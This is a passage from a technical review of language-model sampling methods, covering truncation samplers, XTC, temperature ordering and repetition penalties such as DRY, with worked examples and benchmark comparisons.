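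Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, offer a defence that doesn't depend on a mixture. They treat every sampler as a function that turns one probability distribution into another, and ask what the change gains and loses. Recall is how much of real text the model can produce. Precision is how much of what it produces resembles real text. Training mostly rewards recall, because it minimises

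−Σ p_data(x) · log p_model(x)

which becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything that occurs in the data. To measure precision, Meister and colleagues swap the two distributions:

−Σ p_model(x) · log p_data(x)

The swapped version is large when the model often produces text that is rare in the data. Truncation gives up recall to gain precision. If a person's story says "tooth", top-p at 0.8 gives that story zero probability, and the model's perplexity on it becomes infinite. Perplexity therefore can't measure the benefit of truncation. Meister and colleagues argue that the trade is worthwhile because readers remember a bad sentence but seldom notice which sentences a model can't produce.

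In the experiments, truncation worsened the measures of recall, and some settings improved the measures of precision. The precision measures also tracked MAUVE scores most closely. However, greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable token, gets the best possible precision score and still produces loops. Precision therefore can't be the only goal, and the account includes no guidance on how much recall to give up for it.

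### How XTC works

XTC removes tokens from the top of the distribution. Weidmann proposed it in 2024 under the username p-e-w, and Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *XTC*, give a formal definition with two settings, a threshold τ (tau) and a probability ρ (rho). At each step:

1. XTC collects the tokens with a probability of at least τ. At τ = 0.1, these are "letter", "key" and "ring".
2. If there are fewer than two such tokens, XTC changes nothing.
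3. Otherwise it acts with probability ρ, and with probability 1 − ρ it changes nothing.
4. When it acts, it keeps the least probable token in the collection, "ring", and removes the others.
5. It rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

Removing "letter" and "key" takes away 0.70 of the probability and leaves 0.30. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.30 raises "ring" from 0.12 to 0.40, "map" to 0.27, "spider" to 0.20 and "tooth" to 0.13. The combined probability of the three words below the threshold rises from 0.18 to 0.60.

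XTC leaves the model at least one viable choice. The original proposal, *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)* (p-e-w, 2024), argues that this keeps the text coherent. But the model doesn't have to take that choice, and in the example it picks a word from below the threshold 60% of the time when XTC acts.

The amount removed, M, is the total probability of the collected tokens minus that of the least probable one, here 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70. Because XTC acts with probability ρ, the expected amount removed at each step is ρM, or 0.35 at ρ = 0.5. Over 64 positions of generated text, Weidmann and colleagues found that XTC acted at about 40% of steps and removed about a quarter of the probability.

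The remaining tokens keep their odds relative to each other, so "ring" is still three times as likely as "tooth". Weidmann and colleagues also prove that, by a standard measure called KL divergence, no other distribution without the removed tokens is closer to the original. This follows from the rescaling and is equally true of top-p or min-p, so it doesn't show that XTC removes the right tokens.

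#### When XTC does nothing

The rule in step 2 protects tokens that have a very high probability. After "2 + 2 =", "4" should be the only token above the threshold, so XTC doesn't remove it. With a threshold above 0.5, XTC never removes any tokens, because two tokens can't both exceed it.

The same rule stops XTC from breaking an established loop, because the repeated token is then so likely that no other token reaches a threshold of 0.1. XTC can help only earlier, while the repeated token's probability is still below about 90%.

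The protection also fails if a wrong answer passes the threshold. LostRuins, a developer who commented on the proposal, gave an example that might come from an arithmetic problem, in which one token has a probability of 85%, another has 11% and the rest share 4%. If the 85% token is correct, the model errs 15% of the time without XTC. At ρ = 0.5, XTC removes the correct token half the time, which raises the error rate to 57.5%.

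p-e-w replied to a similar worry that if a token with a 10% chance can derail the text, the text can be derailed without XTC too. That is true, but it would happen much less often. The end of an answer is a good example. Suppose that the token that ends the text has a probability of 60%, and a token that starts another sentence has 30%. At ρ = 0.5, XTC cuts the chance of stopping from 60% to 30%, and does so again at each later stopping point with the same probabilities. Several early users did report overlong answers, while p-e-w saw none in tests on smaller models. The formal version of XTC can therefore protect chosen tokens, such as line breaks and the end of the text. If XTC would remove a protected token, it leaves the whole step unchanged.

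#### Why the threshold is fixed

Min-p sets its cut-off relative to the most probable token, and another commenter asked why XTC doesn't do the same. p-e-w answered with two examples. After "shivers down her", a model might give "spine" 79% and "back" 12%. A relative threshold would have to be about 15% of the top probability or lower for "back" to count as plausible. But after "Behind the door there was a", where the top token, "man", has only 12%, every token above 1.8% would then count as plausible. XTC would remove all of those except the least likely one, leaving mostly very unlikely words.

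A fixed threshold avoids this, but its effect still varies between models. If a model tends to spread its probability over many words, more of them pass 0.1 and XTC removes more. Weidmann and colleagues list this sensitivity among the method's limitations.

#### A different justification

Neither defence of truncation supports XTC. If a word with a probability of 4% must be a real option, then so are "letter" and "key", and removing them does not undo any smoothing. XTC also lowers precision. With the model's own probabilities as the reference, the precision formula, in which lower values mean better precision, gives 1.46 nats for the unaltered distribution, 1.17 after top-p at 0.8, and 2.51 after XTC acts.

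XTC therefore has to be justified on different grounds, namely that the model's most likely words are too likely. Weidmann and colleagues argue that models often give several continuations a reasonable probability but give too much to the most generic one. How much is too much depends on what people want from the text, so we can't judge it from the probabilities alone.

### Combining XTC with truncation

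XTC raises the probability of every token below its threshold, so its effect depends heavily on which of those tokens another sampler has already removed. The table shows the probabilities in the example when XTC acts with a threshold of 0.1.

| Samplers, in order | ring | map | spider | tooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTC alone | 40% | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Min-p at 0.1, then XTC | 46% | 31% | 23% | 0% |
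| XTC, then min-p at 0.1 | 40% | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Top-p at 0.8, then XTC | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| XTC, then top-p at 0.8 | 46% | 31% | 23% | 0% |

Min-p removes "tooth" if it runs before XTC. If it runs after XTC, its cut-off is a tenth of 40% instead of a tenth of 45%, or 4% instead of 4.5%. "Tooth" now has a probability of 13%, so it stays. p-e-w recommends placing XTC after all truncation samplers so that they use the tokens' original probabilities.

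But strict truncation followed by XTC can leave only one word to choose. After top-p at 0.8, only "letter", "key" and "ring" remain. All three pass the threshold, so XTC keeps only "ring". Looser truncation keeps some variety but lets in less likely words. The proposal pairs XTC with min-p at 0.02, which would keep all six words here.

In the "spine" example, the words other than "spine" and "back" share 9% of the probability. When XTC removes "spine", their share rises to 43%. Some of these words may be good alternatives, but a real vocabulary also has a tail of thousands of tokens, and without truncation their probabilities rise by the same factor.

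Truncation samplers also affect each other. Top-k with k = 3 raises the combined probability of "letter" and "key" to 85%, so top-p at 0.8 then keeps only those two. If top-p runs first, all three words survive. Nguyen and colleagues advise using min-p as the main truncation method, partly because people have tuned the usual settings for each sampler on its own.

### Why the order of temperature matters

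Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. At temperature 2, the six probabilities flatten to 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.09. Top-p at 0.8 then keeps four words instead of three, and min-p at 0.1 keeps all six instead of five. If truncation comes first, top-p still keeps three words and min-p five, and temperature only shifts probability among them.

The effect on min-p is easier to see in logits. Dividing the logits by T means that min-p keeps every token for which

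z_max − z(x) ≤ T · ln(1/m)

At m = 0.1, the permitted gap is 2.3 at temperature 1 and 4.6 at temperature 2. In top-nσ, by contrast, temperature divides the gap and the standard deviation by the same number. *Top-nσ* (2024) uses this to prove that the sampler keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Top-k does too, because temperature doesn't change the ranking. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes another rule with this property, which cuts the sorted logits at a sharp drop.

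Samplers can keep very different numbers of tokens from a full vocabulary. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied temperature first and counted the tokens that each sampler kept in texts from ten models. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the median count rose from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p at 0.9 and from 1 to 14 for min-p at 0.1, but stayed at 1 for top-nσ. When they truncated before applying temperature, min-p no longer collapsed at high temperatures.

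Near temperature 1, the order of temperature scaling and truncation matters much less. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested both orders for top-p and min-p on seven models. Reversing the order changed accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice questions by at most 4 points at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. The two orders are equivalent at 1.0, so only the result at 0.7 tests the effect of order. Each task had only 50 questions, so the tests could have missed small effects.

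The same settings can therefore give different results in different software. Roush and colleagues note that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature before truncating by default, while llama.cpp truncates first.

Temperature has an even stronger effect on XTC. At temperature 2, five of the six words pass the threshold of 0.1, so XTC removes four of them and leaves only "spider" at 55% and "tooth" at 45%. At temperature 0.5, only "letter" and "key" pass, and XTC removes just "letter". A user who raises the temperature to get more variety may therefore make XTC remove many more words, unless the software applies temperature last.

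### Does creativity require a new ranking?

In proposing XTC, p-e-w argued that all widely used samplers, apart from special cases such as repetition penalties, keep tokens in the same order of probability, so the most likely token remains the most likely. On this argument, a user who wants more creative text can only allow more low-probability tokens or raise their probability, which usually makes the text incoherent.

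The claim about existing samplers is nearly right. Top-k, top-p, min-p, eta sampling, top-nσ and temperature all preserve the ranking of words by probability. Locally typical sampling is an exception because it can remove the most probable word, as Hewitt and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier.

A sampler that preserves the ranking can never give the third most likely word a probability above one third, because two other words are at least as likely. XTC can exceed this limit. After min-p, it raises "ring", the third most likely word, to 46% when it acts.

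But output can become more varied while the words keep the same ranking. LostRuins asked whether a high temperature after truncation would have an effect similar to excluding the top choices. The table compares the two methods, both starting from the five words that min-p keeps at 0.1. The last column gives the chance that two separate answers use the same word.

| Setting after min-p | letter | key | ring | map | spider | Same word twice |
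|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47% | 26% | 13% | 8% | 6% | 31% |
| Temperature 2 | 33% | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | 23% |
| XTC, ρ = 0.5 | 23% | 13% | 29% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| XTC, ρ = 1 | 0% | 0% | 46% | 31% | 23% | 36% |

In this invented single-step example, temperature 2 adds about as much variety as XTC at ρ = 0.5 while keeping the words in the same order of probability. At ρ = 1, XTC always removes the same two words, so two answers are more likely to match than with XTC off. Over whole texts, however, Weidmann and colleagues measured more variety at ρ = 1.

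p-e-w replied that a high temperature throws away information, because it makes all the remaining words almost equally likely. After strict truncation only one or two words may be left to choose from, and after loose truncation the model can no longer tell good words from poor ones. XTC keeps the relative odds of the words that remain. This is a fair point about those words, but XTC also throws away information, namely that the model preferred "letter" to "ring" by almost four to one.

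The argument is also about single tokens, and a sampler that keeps their ranking can still change which whole text is most likely. Suppose a story starts with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. A leads to two equally likely endings, and B leads to only one. The most likely story starts with B and has a probability of 40%, against 30% for each story that starts with A. At temperature 0.5, A's probability rises to 69% and B's falls to 31%. Each story that starts with A now has a probability of about 35%, which makes it more likely than the one that starts with B, although no token has changed rank.

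The ranking argument shows that only a sampler that changes the ranking can make a model's second or third choice more likely than its first. That change is useful if the first choice is a cliché, but it makes the text worse if the first choice is the best word. The argument doesn't rule out that other samplers can make a model more creative.

### What a sampler can bring out

Any sampler that uses only token probabilities, such as XTC, top-p or min-p, treats a cliché and a correct answer the same way if the probabilities are the same. Suppose a model gives "spine" 79% and "back" 12%, and in another conversation gives the right answer to a sum 79% and a wrong one 12%. At ρ = 0.5, XTC cuts the chance of "spine" to 39.5%, which a writer might welcome, but it also cuts the chance of the correct answer to 39.5%. A rule could exempt digits, for instance, but it would then be using information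 other than the probabilities.

A sampler also cannot detect whether an alternative has a different meaning. p-e-w concedes that "shivers down her back" may be just as bad as "shivers down her spine". Replacing one with the other raises lexical diversity but hardly changes the meaning.

Even so, one changed word can matter a great deal, because the model continues from whatever the sampler chose. Once the box contains a ring instead of a letter, the model bases every later prediction on a story about a ring. If it can write that story well but seldom starts it, a sampler can get the model to write it by changing a single word. Weidmann and colleagues accept that XTC can only redirect a model among plausible words, not give it an ability it lacks.

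The original probability of the necessary words also limits what a sampler can do. When XTC acts in the example, it multiplies the remaining probabilities by 3.3. A word at 12% becomes the most likely one, but a word at 0.001% only reaches 0.0033%. If a good passage needs several words that unlikely in a row, changing the sampler won't produce it reliably. Making those words likely would take a different prompt or more training.

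## Controlled tests of loop suppression and its cost in accuracy

A sampler that suppresses repetition lowers the scores of tokens the model was about to write, and some of those tokens are correct. A good test therefore measures both how many loops the sampler removes and how many correct answers it makes wrong. Two groups have tested DRY this way, and they disagree about how much it reduces accuracy.

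### The DRY benchmark

The first group includes Weidmann, who invented DRY and is the lead author of *Don't Repeat Yourself*, but a co-author designed and ran the experiments. The experiments used three instruction-tuned models (Qwen 2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen 2.5-7B) and 240 prompts, 72 for tuning and 168 for the test.

The prompts belong to nine families. Some are meant to provoke loops, such as long chats and texts with a loop inserted. Others require repetition, such as refrains, tables and exact quotations. One family consists of ordinary prompts, used to check that DRY leaves normal text alone. The models answered with three random seeds, at temperature 1 without truncation, and wrote at most 256 tokens per answer.

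The main measure, the suffix-extension rate SER@4, is the share of tokens that continue a word-for-word copy of earlier text after at least four copied tokens. SER@8 requires at least eight copied tokens. Distinct-4 is the number of different four-token sequences as a share of all four-token sequences, and loop-free length is the number of tokens a text runs without a loop.

| Method | SER@4 | SER@8 | Distinct-4 | Loop-free length |
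|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.958 | 100 |
| Placebo | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.957 | 88 |
| Presence penalty | 0.112 | 0.064 | 0.959 | 99 |
| Frequency penalty | 0.097 | 0.056 | 0.967 | 135 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.969 | 137 |
| DRY | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.975 | 107 |
| No-repeat n-gram blocking | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.986 | 102 |

DRY cut SER@4 by 47% and SER@8 by 81%. It beat the repetition penalty on all three models, though only narrowly on Llama 3.2-3B (0.086 against 0.093). When texts with and without DRY were compared in pairs, SER@4 fell in 38% of the pairs, rose noticeably in 4%, and changed little in the rest.

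The repetition penalty gave a longer loop-free length than DRY, 137 tokens against 107. This fits DRY's formula, which barely penalises the first few tokens of a copy. With DRY, copies start almost as early as they would without it, but they seldom grow beyond seven or eight tokens. A repetition penalty delays the first copy but does less to stop it once it has started.

The placebo penalises random tokens as often as DRY penalises its targets. It had almost no effect, so merely changing some tokens' scores is not enough to reduce repetition. But the placebo is a weak control, because these models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens. If it picks from all of them, it will hardly ever penalise a token the model was about to generate. A placebo that sometimes penalised the model's most likely token would be a harder test.

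#### What the loop rate counts

SER@4 measures almost exactly what DRY penalises, so DRY starts with an advantage over methods that act on single tokens. The measure also can't distinguish a loop from a copy that the user asked for. On the exact-quotation prompts, a model that garbles the quotation gets a lower SER@4 than one that quotes perfectly, and the average in the table counts this as an improvement. *Don't Repeat Yourself* reports less copying on these prompts but gives no figure for how many quotations were correct. Like other scores based on exact matches, SER@4 also misses repetition that is reworded.

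The table may also not compare the methods at their best settings. The figures for the repetition penalty are an average over two strengths, 1.1 and 1.2, while DRY has one tuned setting. The tuning was supposed to find the lowest SER@4 that kept distinct-4 above 0.94. A stronger frequency penalty should lower SER@4 and raise distinct-4, yet the researchers chose 0.5 from a range that went up to 1.5. DRY's tuned values are the same as its original defaults, although stronger values were available.

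The n-gram blocking result is also puzzling because the listed setting bans any repeated run of four tokens, which should make SER@4 exactly zero. A rate of 0.043 suggests that the ban applied to longer runs or that the measure doesn't match its definition.

The study also used MAUVE to measure how closely the outputs resembled human-written Wikipedia text. DRY had the highest average score, 0.095, compared with 0.077 with no control. But the placebo averaged 0.085 and beat DRY on the 7-billion-parameter model, and the repetition penalty's score ranged from 0.049 on one model to 0.147 on another. The scores vary too much to show that DRY makes text more like human writing.

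#### Everyday settings

Many people sample at lower temperatures and with truncation. On the two smaller models, changing from temperature 1 without truncation to temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9 raised SER@4 from 0.106 to 0.136. Adding DRY at the new settings lowered it to 0.079, a reduction of about two-fifths. Going back to the original settings would remove about a fifth of the repetition without DRY, but it would also let in more unlikely tokens.

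The 256-token limit matters more, because the benchmark can't show loops that begin after a page of text or the damage a penalty does as it builds up over a long answer.

### Accuracy on a larger model

The researchers then tested two larger models, compressed to four bits per weight to save memory. DRY roughly halved SER@4 on both, from 0.088 to 0.042 on Llama-3-70B and from 0.076 to 0.039 on GPT-OSS-120B. They measured accuracy only on the Llama model, using three benchmarks: MT-Bench, which grades chat answers out of ten; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions; and GSM8k, a set of school-level math word problems.

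| Method | SER@4 | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.088 | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| DRY | 0.042 | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| Repetition penalty | 0.065 | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| No-repeat n-gram blocking | 0.035 | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |

Blocking lowers accuracy because a worked solution has to repeat phrases from the question, such as "the number of apples", and blocking forbids the fourth token of each repeated phrase.

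Part of the gap on MMLU may come from the prompt, which contained five solved examples. If each example ends with "Answer:" and a letter, a ban on repeated four-token runs can prevent the model from answering B when any example's answer was B, even if B is correct. DRY avoids this because its backward count stops at the colon.

DRY's scores are almost identical to those with no repetition control. *Don't Repeat Yourself* concludes from this that DRY is safe to leave on by default in general-purpose chat, but the benchmarks are a narrow basis for that conclusion. Multiple-choice answers require little copying, and school-level word problems mostly need short calculations. These tasks can show whether a penalty damages ordinary wording, but they barely test long exact copying, which is DRY's particular weakness.

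### An independent test of DRY

Chen and Wang, who did not help develop DRY, tested it with longer answers. They let models write up to 3,000 tokens at each developer's recommended sampler settings, and counted a loop only when a sequence of at least four tokens occurred five or more times in a row and covered at least 60 tokens in total. This definition is much closer to what a user would call a loop than SER@4 is.

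Five models each produced 360 answers to prompts for structured output such as tables, logs and JSON. Without DRY, 319 of the 1,800 answers looped until they hit the length limit, compared with 150 with DRY. This reduction of about half is close to the result DRY's inventor got on a different measure.

#### The loops that survive

In free generation on six models, Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY. All of them contained sequence breakers, such as line breaks and colons, with no more than seven tokens between breakers. These breakers reset DRY's count.

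A controlled test confirmed that breakers were keeping DRY from unlocking loops. A loop is locked when truncation has removed every alternative to the next repeated token, so the model can't leave it. Each test sentence was repeated many times in the context, with a colon, which is a breaker, inserted at regular intervals. With a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the loops that top-p had locked stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2% when the colon came after every eight. With semicolons, which are not breakers, DRY unlocked all 2,843 loops.

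The same method shows that some older penalties do little once a loop is established. With top-p at 0.9, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the test loops locked in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty of 0.5 left at least 56% locked when it counted only the last 64 tokens, but left no loops locked when it counted the whole context. The amount of text a penalty counts can therefore matter as much as its strength.

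A model can stay in a loop for a long time even when its sampler allows tokens that would end it. Sampling at temperature 0.6 without truncation always allows such tokens, but 53 of Qwen3-4B's 360 structured answers still looped until they reached the limit, compared with 59 at the model's recommended settings.

Chen and Wang propose an extra penalty to deal with the remaining loops. It looks at the last 24 tokens, ignores breakers, and counts how many times the same 24 tokens have led to the same next token. From the second occurrence on, it subtracts

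0.8 × 3^(c − 2)

where c is the count. The penalty is 0.8 at a count of two, 7.2 at four and 21.6 at five. When they added this rule to DRY, no answer looped to the limit. When they used it instead of DRY's penalty on match length, one did.

#### The cost in mathematics

DRY lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8k and MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. Chen and Wang attribute the loss to the penalty on match length, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. Accuracy returned to its original level when they used their own rule without that penalty, which supports this explanation.

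Suppose a model has to repeat the equation "2x + 3y − 7 = 15" from earlier in a solution, and each symbol is one token. If the model would otherwise give each correct token a probability of 99.9%, DRY lowers the probability of "7" to about 36% and that of the equals sign to 0.2%, so the model will almost certainly miscopy the equation.

Greater confidence helps only a little. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 99.9999% would still write "7" almost every time and the equals sign about two times in three, but the next penalty, 23, would almost rule out "15".

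This result doesn't directly contradict the 92.0% on GSM8k for Llama-3-70B, because the models tested here were much smaller. A larger model may assign a higher probability to its top token at each step, and it may write shorter solutions with less copying. But small models loop more, so their users have the most reason to turn DRY on, and the warning from Chen and Wang is more relevant to them than the reassuring Llama-3-70B result.

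#### Copying and lists

Accuracy fell most when users asked for exact repetition. The models completed more than 90% of such requests without DRY and about 10% with it. In a stricter copying test with 160 attempts per model, DRY reduced successes from 126 to 29 on one model and from 120 to 17 on the other. With the rule that counts recurrences, the models succeeded 76 and 62 times, so that rule also interferes with legitimate copying, though less than DRY does. The original DRY benchmark did not include such figures and could count a failed quotation as a reduction in looping.

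DRY made lists less repetitive but also less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B produced 71.5% of the requested number of items with DRY and 66.1% without it, and the share of duplicates fell from 23.0% to 12.9%. On 24 tasks with reference answers, Chen and Wang also measured F1, a score that combines the share of correct records a model finds with the share of its records that are correct. With DRY, F1 fell from 31.5% to 24.8% on Llama and from 31.3% to 18.6% on Qwen3-4B. DRY may push a model that has run out of good items to invent new ones instead of repeating itself.

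The older repetition penalty outperformed DRY in one of these tests. On Qwen3-4B, a mild penalty of 1.1 over the last 4,096 tokens produced 52.9% of the requested items, compared with 40.5% for DRY, and 22 answers looped until they reached the length limit, compared with 31 for DRY. The penalty also produced more valid JSON, although that comparison used only 45 answers per method. The test covered one model and one kind of task, but it shows that DRY is not always the better choice.

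Chen and Wang have an interest in promoting their own method, so further independent tests would be valuable. But they report its failures, and they test long answers and requests to copy text, which the original benchmark left out.

### Choosing a penalty strength

If every penalty costs something, people need a way to decide how much accuracy to give up. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, propose a single score for this purpose. RAP stands for Repetition-Aware Performance, and the formula is

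RAP = P × (1 − RR)³

P is the ordinary score for the task, and RR is the repetition ratio, the share of characters that belong to repeats, not counting the first occurrence of a phrase. In the paper's example, a model correctly names Panama's two currencies and then keeps repeating "United States Dollar". The answer is fully correct, but 37.3% of it is repetition, so its score falls from 100% to 24.6%.

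The tests covered twelve open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, nine on answering questions and three on translating Chinese novels into English. The repetition penalties ranged from 1.0 (no penalty) to 1.3 in steps of 0.02 for questions, and went up to only 1.1 for translation. All the tests used temperature zero, where loops are most common.

Stronger penalties generally reduced repetition but often lowered the task score, and the best setting depended on the model, the task and the prompt. On one set of questions, Phi-3-mini did much worse with penalties above 1.14, while Llama-3-8B improved as the penalty increased. In one comparison on Phi-3-mini, the ordinary score was highest without a penalty, at 0.264, but 6.07% of the text was repetition. A penalty of 1.1 gave the highest RAP, removing nearly all the repetition and lowering the ordinary score by only 0.003.

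That trade is easy to accept, but harder cases depend on the cube in the formula. When there is little repetition, each percentage point of it lowers the score by about 3%. A model with 6.07% repetition therefore loses 17% of its score, so eliminating that repetition would raise its RAP even with a large drop in accuracy. Huang and colleagues chose the cube over four alternatives because it gave the largest reduction in repetition minus the loss in performance. That comparison assumes that a point of repetition matters as much as a point of performance, but the formula is supposed to determine their relative importance. Someone extracting facts for a database might give accuracy much more weight than RAP does, and someone running a chatbot might give it less.

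The repetition ratio also doesn't show how many users a problem affects. With one prompt format, only 3.8% of Gemma-1.1-7B's answers contained repetition, but they were so long that repeats made up 91.5% of all its text. For Llama-3-70B, 30% of answers contained repetition, but repeats made up only 1.3% of the text. The same penalty may not suit both Gemma's rare but complete failures and Llama's frequent, mostly harmless repeated phrases.

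A repetition penalty is not always necessary. Using each model's own chat format instead of a generic prompt reduced repetition in answers to questions, but not in translations.

### Descriptions of videos

A repetition penalty can also make a description less faithful to what it describes. In *VIDEOSTF*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) studied ten models that describe videos, using 10,000 clips. They counted a description as repetitive if any run of five tokens occurred more than once. About 79% to 91% of the descriptions from ShareGPT4Video, one of the worst models, were repetitive, depending on how many frames of each clip it received.

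Changing the sampling settings, removing redundant frames and rewording the prompt had little effect, but the repetition penalty reduced ShareGPT4Video's rate from 82% to 56% at a strength of 1.1 and to 27% at 1.2.

Cao and colleagues measured the cost on another model, using CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how well a text matches an image.

| Repetition penalty | Repetitive descriptions | Change in CLIPScore |
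|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | none |
| 1.2 | 36% | −2.7% |
| 1.3 | 10% | −5.5% |

The descriptions did not get shorter, so missing text can't explain the drop. Plausibly, it happened because repeated phrases often refer to the same person or object. A description may need to mention "the man in the blue shirt" twice, and a model that has to avoid those words may choose less accurate ones. The threshold of a single repeated phrase makes this more likely, because it counts such mentions as failures along with real loops. Most of the repetition in the study was moderate, and relatively few descriptions reached the length limit.

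Accuracy on multiple-choice and short-answer questions did not change at any penalty strength, because the answers were too short to repeat anything. If Cao and colleagues had used only those questions, they would have found no loss of accuracy. Any study that tests a repetition penalty on short answers and then recommends it for long ones has the same problem.

#### Repetition caused by the software

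Some repetition has a technical cause that a penalty doesn't address. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tokens Are Anchors*, studied diffusion models that describe images. These models start with a row of blanks and fill in several at each step, rather than writing from left to right. The software can save time by reusing intermediate results from earlier steps, but this caching made the model repeat tokens.

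Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy that acts inside the model. It strengthens each token's attention to its neighbours and factors in the uncertainty of nearby tokens when choosing which blanks to fill next. This removed up to 92% of immediate repeats and improved accuracy on several benchmarks of image understanding. Both improvements probably occurred because the method repaired some of the disruption from caching. An ordinary penalty would only have blocked the repeated token and left the model to choose another from the same disrupted scores.

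### Loops in long reasoning

Reasoning models write far more than 256 tokens, which gives loops more time to develop. Pipis and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 tokens and counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model they tested looped on some problems, and larger models looped less than smaller models in the same family. In the Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 families, some reasoning models looped heavily while the ordinary instruction-tuned versions hardly looped, so chat models' loop rates don't reliably predict those of reasoning models.

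These tests used no penalties. *LZ Penalty* reports that the standard repetition and frequency penalties, at values up to 1.5 and 1 respectively, fail to stop loops in open reasoning models. One possible reason, judging from how the penalties are calculated, is that after thousands of tokens, most of the words that could lead out of a loop have also appeared before. A repetition penalty then lowers their scores along with the looping token's, so the looping token can stay ahead. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score more the more often it has appeared, but by then it has also built up on every common word and symbol.

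DRY can help a reasoning model finish its reasoning within the limit. In Chen and Wang's structured-output test, Qwen3-4B did so in 62.2% of cases by default and 68.3% with DRY. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation had a similar effect, at 69.2%. But DRY's losses on mathematics show that finishing more often doesn't guarantee more correct answers. DRY's net effect depends on how many answers the model was losing to loops and how much the task needs exact copying, which DRY can disrupt.

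Code generation has a similar trade-off. In *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025), CodeLlama-7B's outputs ran to the 1,024-token limit under greedy decoding. A repetition penalty shortened them to 689 tokens on average, but one of the benchmark's quality scores fell from 0.455 to 0.413.

#### Penalties during training

Two studies penalised repetition while training a model to reason, and got opposite results. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to pad its reasoning with repetition because the training reward favoured longer reasoning. Penalising repeated runs of tokens shortened the reasoning and improved the results. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens rather than to the whole answer.

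*HAPO* (2025) describes a cruder penalty, which lowered the reward by the share of the answer's tokens that belonged to any repeated run of three tokens. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5% on GSM8k, 8% on MATH-500 and 9% on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The researchers suspected that the penalty was too strong and suggested using longer runs.

These methods change the model's weights, so their results don't apply directly to samplers, but they are consistent with DRY's results on mathematics. Correct reasoning repeats many short expressions, so a rule that penalises every three-token repeat penalises correct reasoning as well as loops. The rule Chen and Wang added applies only when the same 24 tokens recur, and when used alone it avoided the loss of accuracy seen with DRY.

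## Controlled tests of diversity and quality

Researchers can test DRY and the older penalties by counting repetition loops in the output. XTC and the newer truncation samplers are meant to make text more varied or more accurate without lowering its quality, which is harder to test because nonsense also scores well on the usual measures of variety.

### XTC on creative prompts

The main test of XTC is the August 2026 study by Weidmann and colleagues. As with DRY, the sampler's inventor is the lead author, and a co-author designed and ran the experiments. The study compared XTC with plain sampling at temperature 1, using creative-writing prompts on four open models. The two larger models were given 24 prompts each and the two smaller ones 10 each. The repeated-trigram rate is the share of three-token runs that occur more than once in a text.

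| Model | Distinct-2, plain | Distinct-2, XTC | Reported gain | Repeated trigrams, plain | Repeated trigrams, XTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.704 | 0.784 | 11.4% | 0.047 | 0.025 |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.615 | 0.751 | 13.6% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.609 | 0.689 | 13.1% | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.568 | 0.653 | 15.1% | 0.040 | 0.029 |

With XTC, repeated trigrams fell by 27% to 47%. On Gemma 3 27B, distinct-2 rose on all 24 prompts. XTC doesn't check for repetition, so the drop is a side effect of choosing less predictable words.

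XTC clearly raised distinct-2, but the size of the gain is less certain. The DeepSeek figures are inconsistent, since a rise from 0.615 to 0.751 is 22%, not the reported 13.6%. The researchers repeated that run because the first produced only the model's reasoning and no finished answers, so the table may mix results from both runs.

They also claim that the gain grows with model size. Their graph shows this for three models but leaves out the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which gained slightly more than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. The confidence intervals overlap, and they ran the smallest model with different XTC settings from the two largest.

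All four gains come from the strongest XTC setting tried on each model, with ρ (the chance that XTC acts when it can) at 0.75 or 1. At ρ = 0.5, distinct-2 on Gemma 3 27B rose by 8%.

Top-p and locally typical sampling, both at 0.95, scored below plain sampling on distinct-2. Weidmann and colleagues take this as a sign that cutting unlikely words is the wrong remedy for generic text. But a rare word that makes no sense also raises distinct-2, so a sampler that removes such words can lower the score while improving the text.

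### Wording and meaning

The study's most detailed comparison uses ten measures. Eight are based on wording, and the other two use embeddings to compare meaning. The table includes one of those two, the average distance between the embeddings of texts written for the same prompt. All the figures are for Gemma 3 27B.

| Setting | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Embedding distance |
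|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.609 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| XTC, medium (ρ = 0.5) | 0.658 | 0.225 | 0.293 |
| XTC, ρ = 0.75, threshold 0.05 | 0.770 | 0.152 | 0.352 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 0.742 | 0.191 | 0.356 |
| Temperature 1.3 with XTC, ρ = 0.75 | 0.841 | 0.113 | 0.448 |

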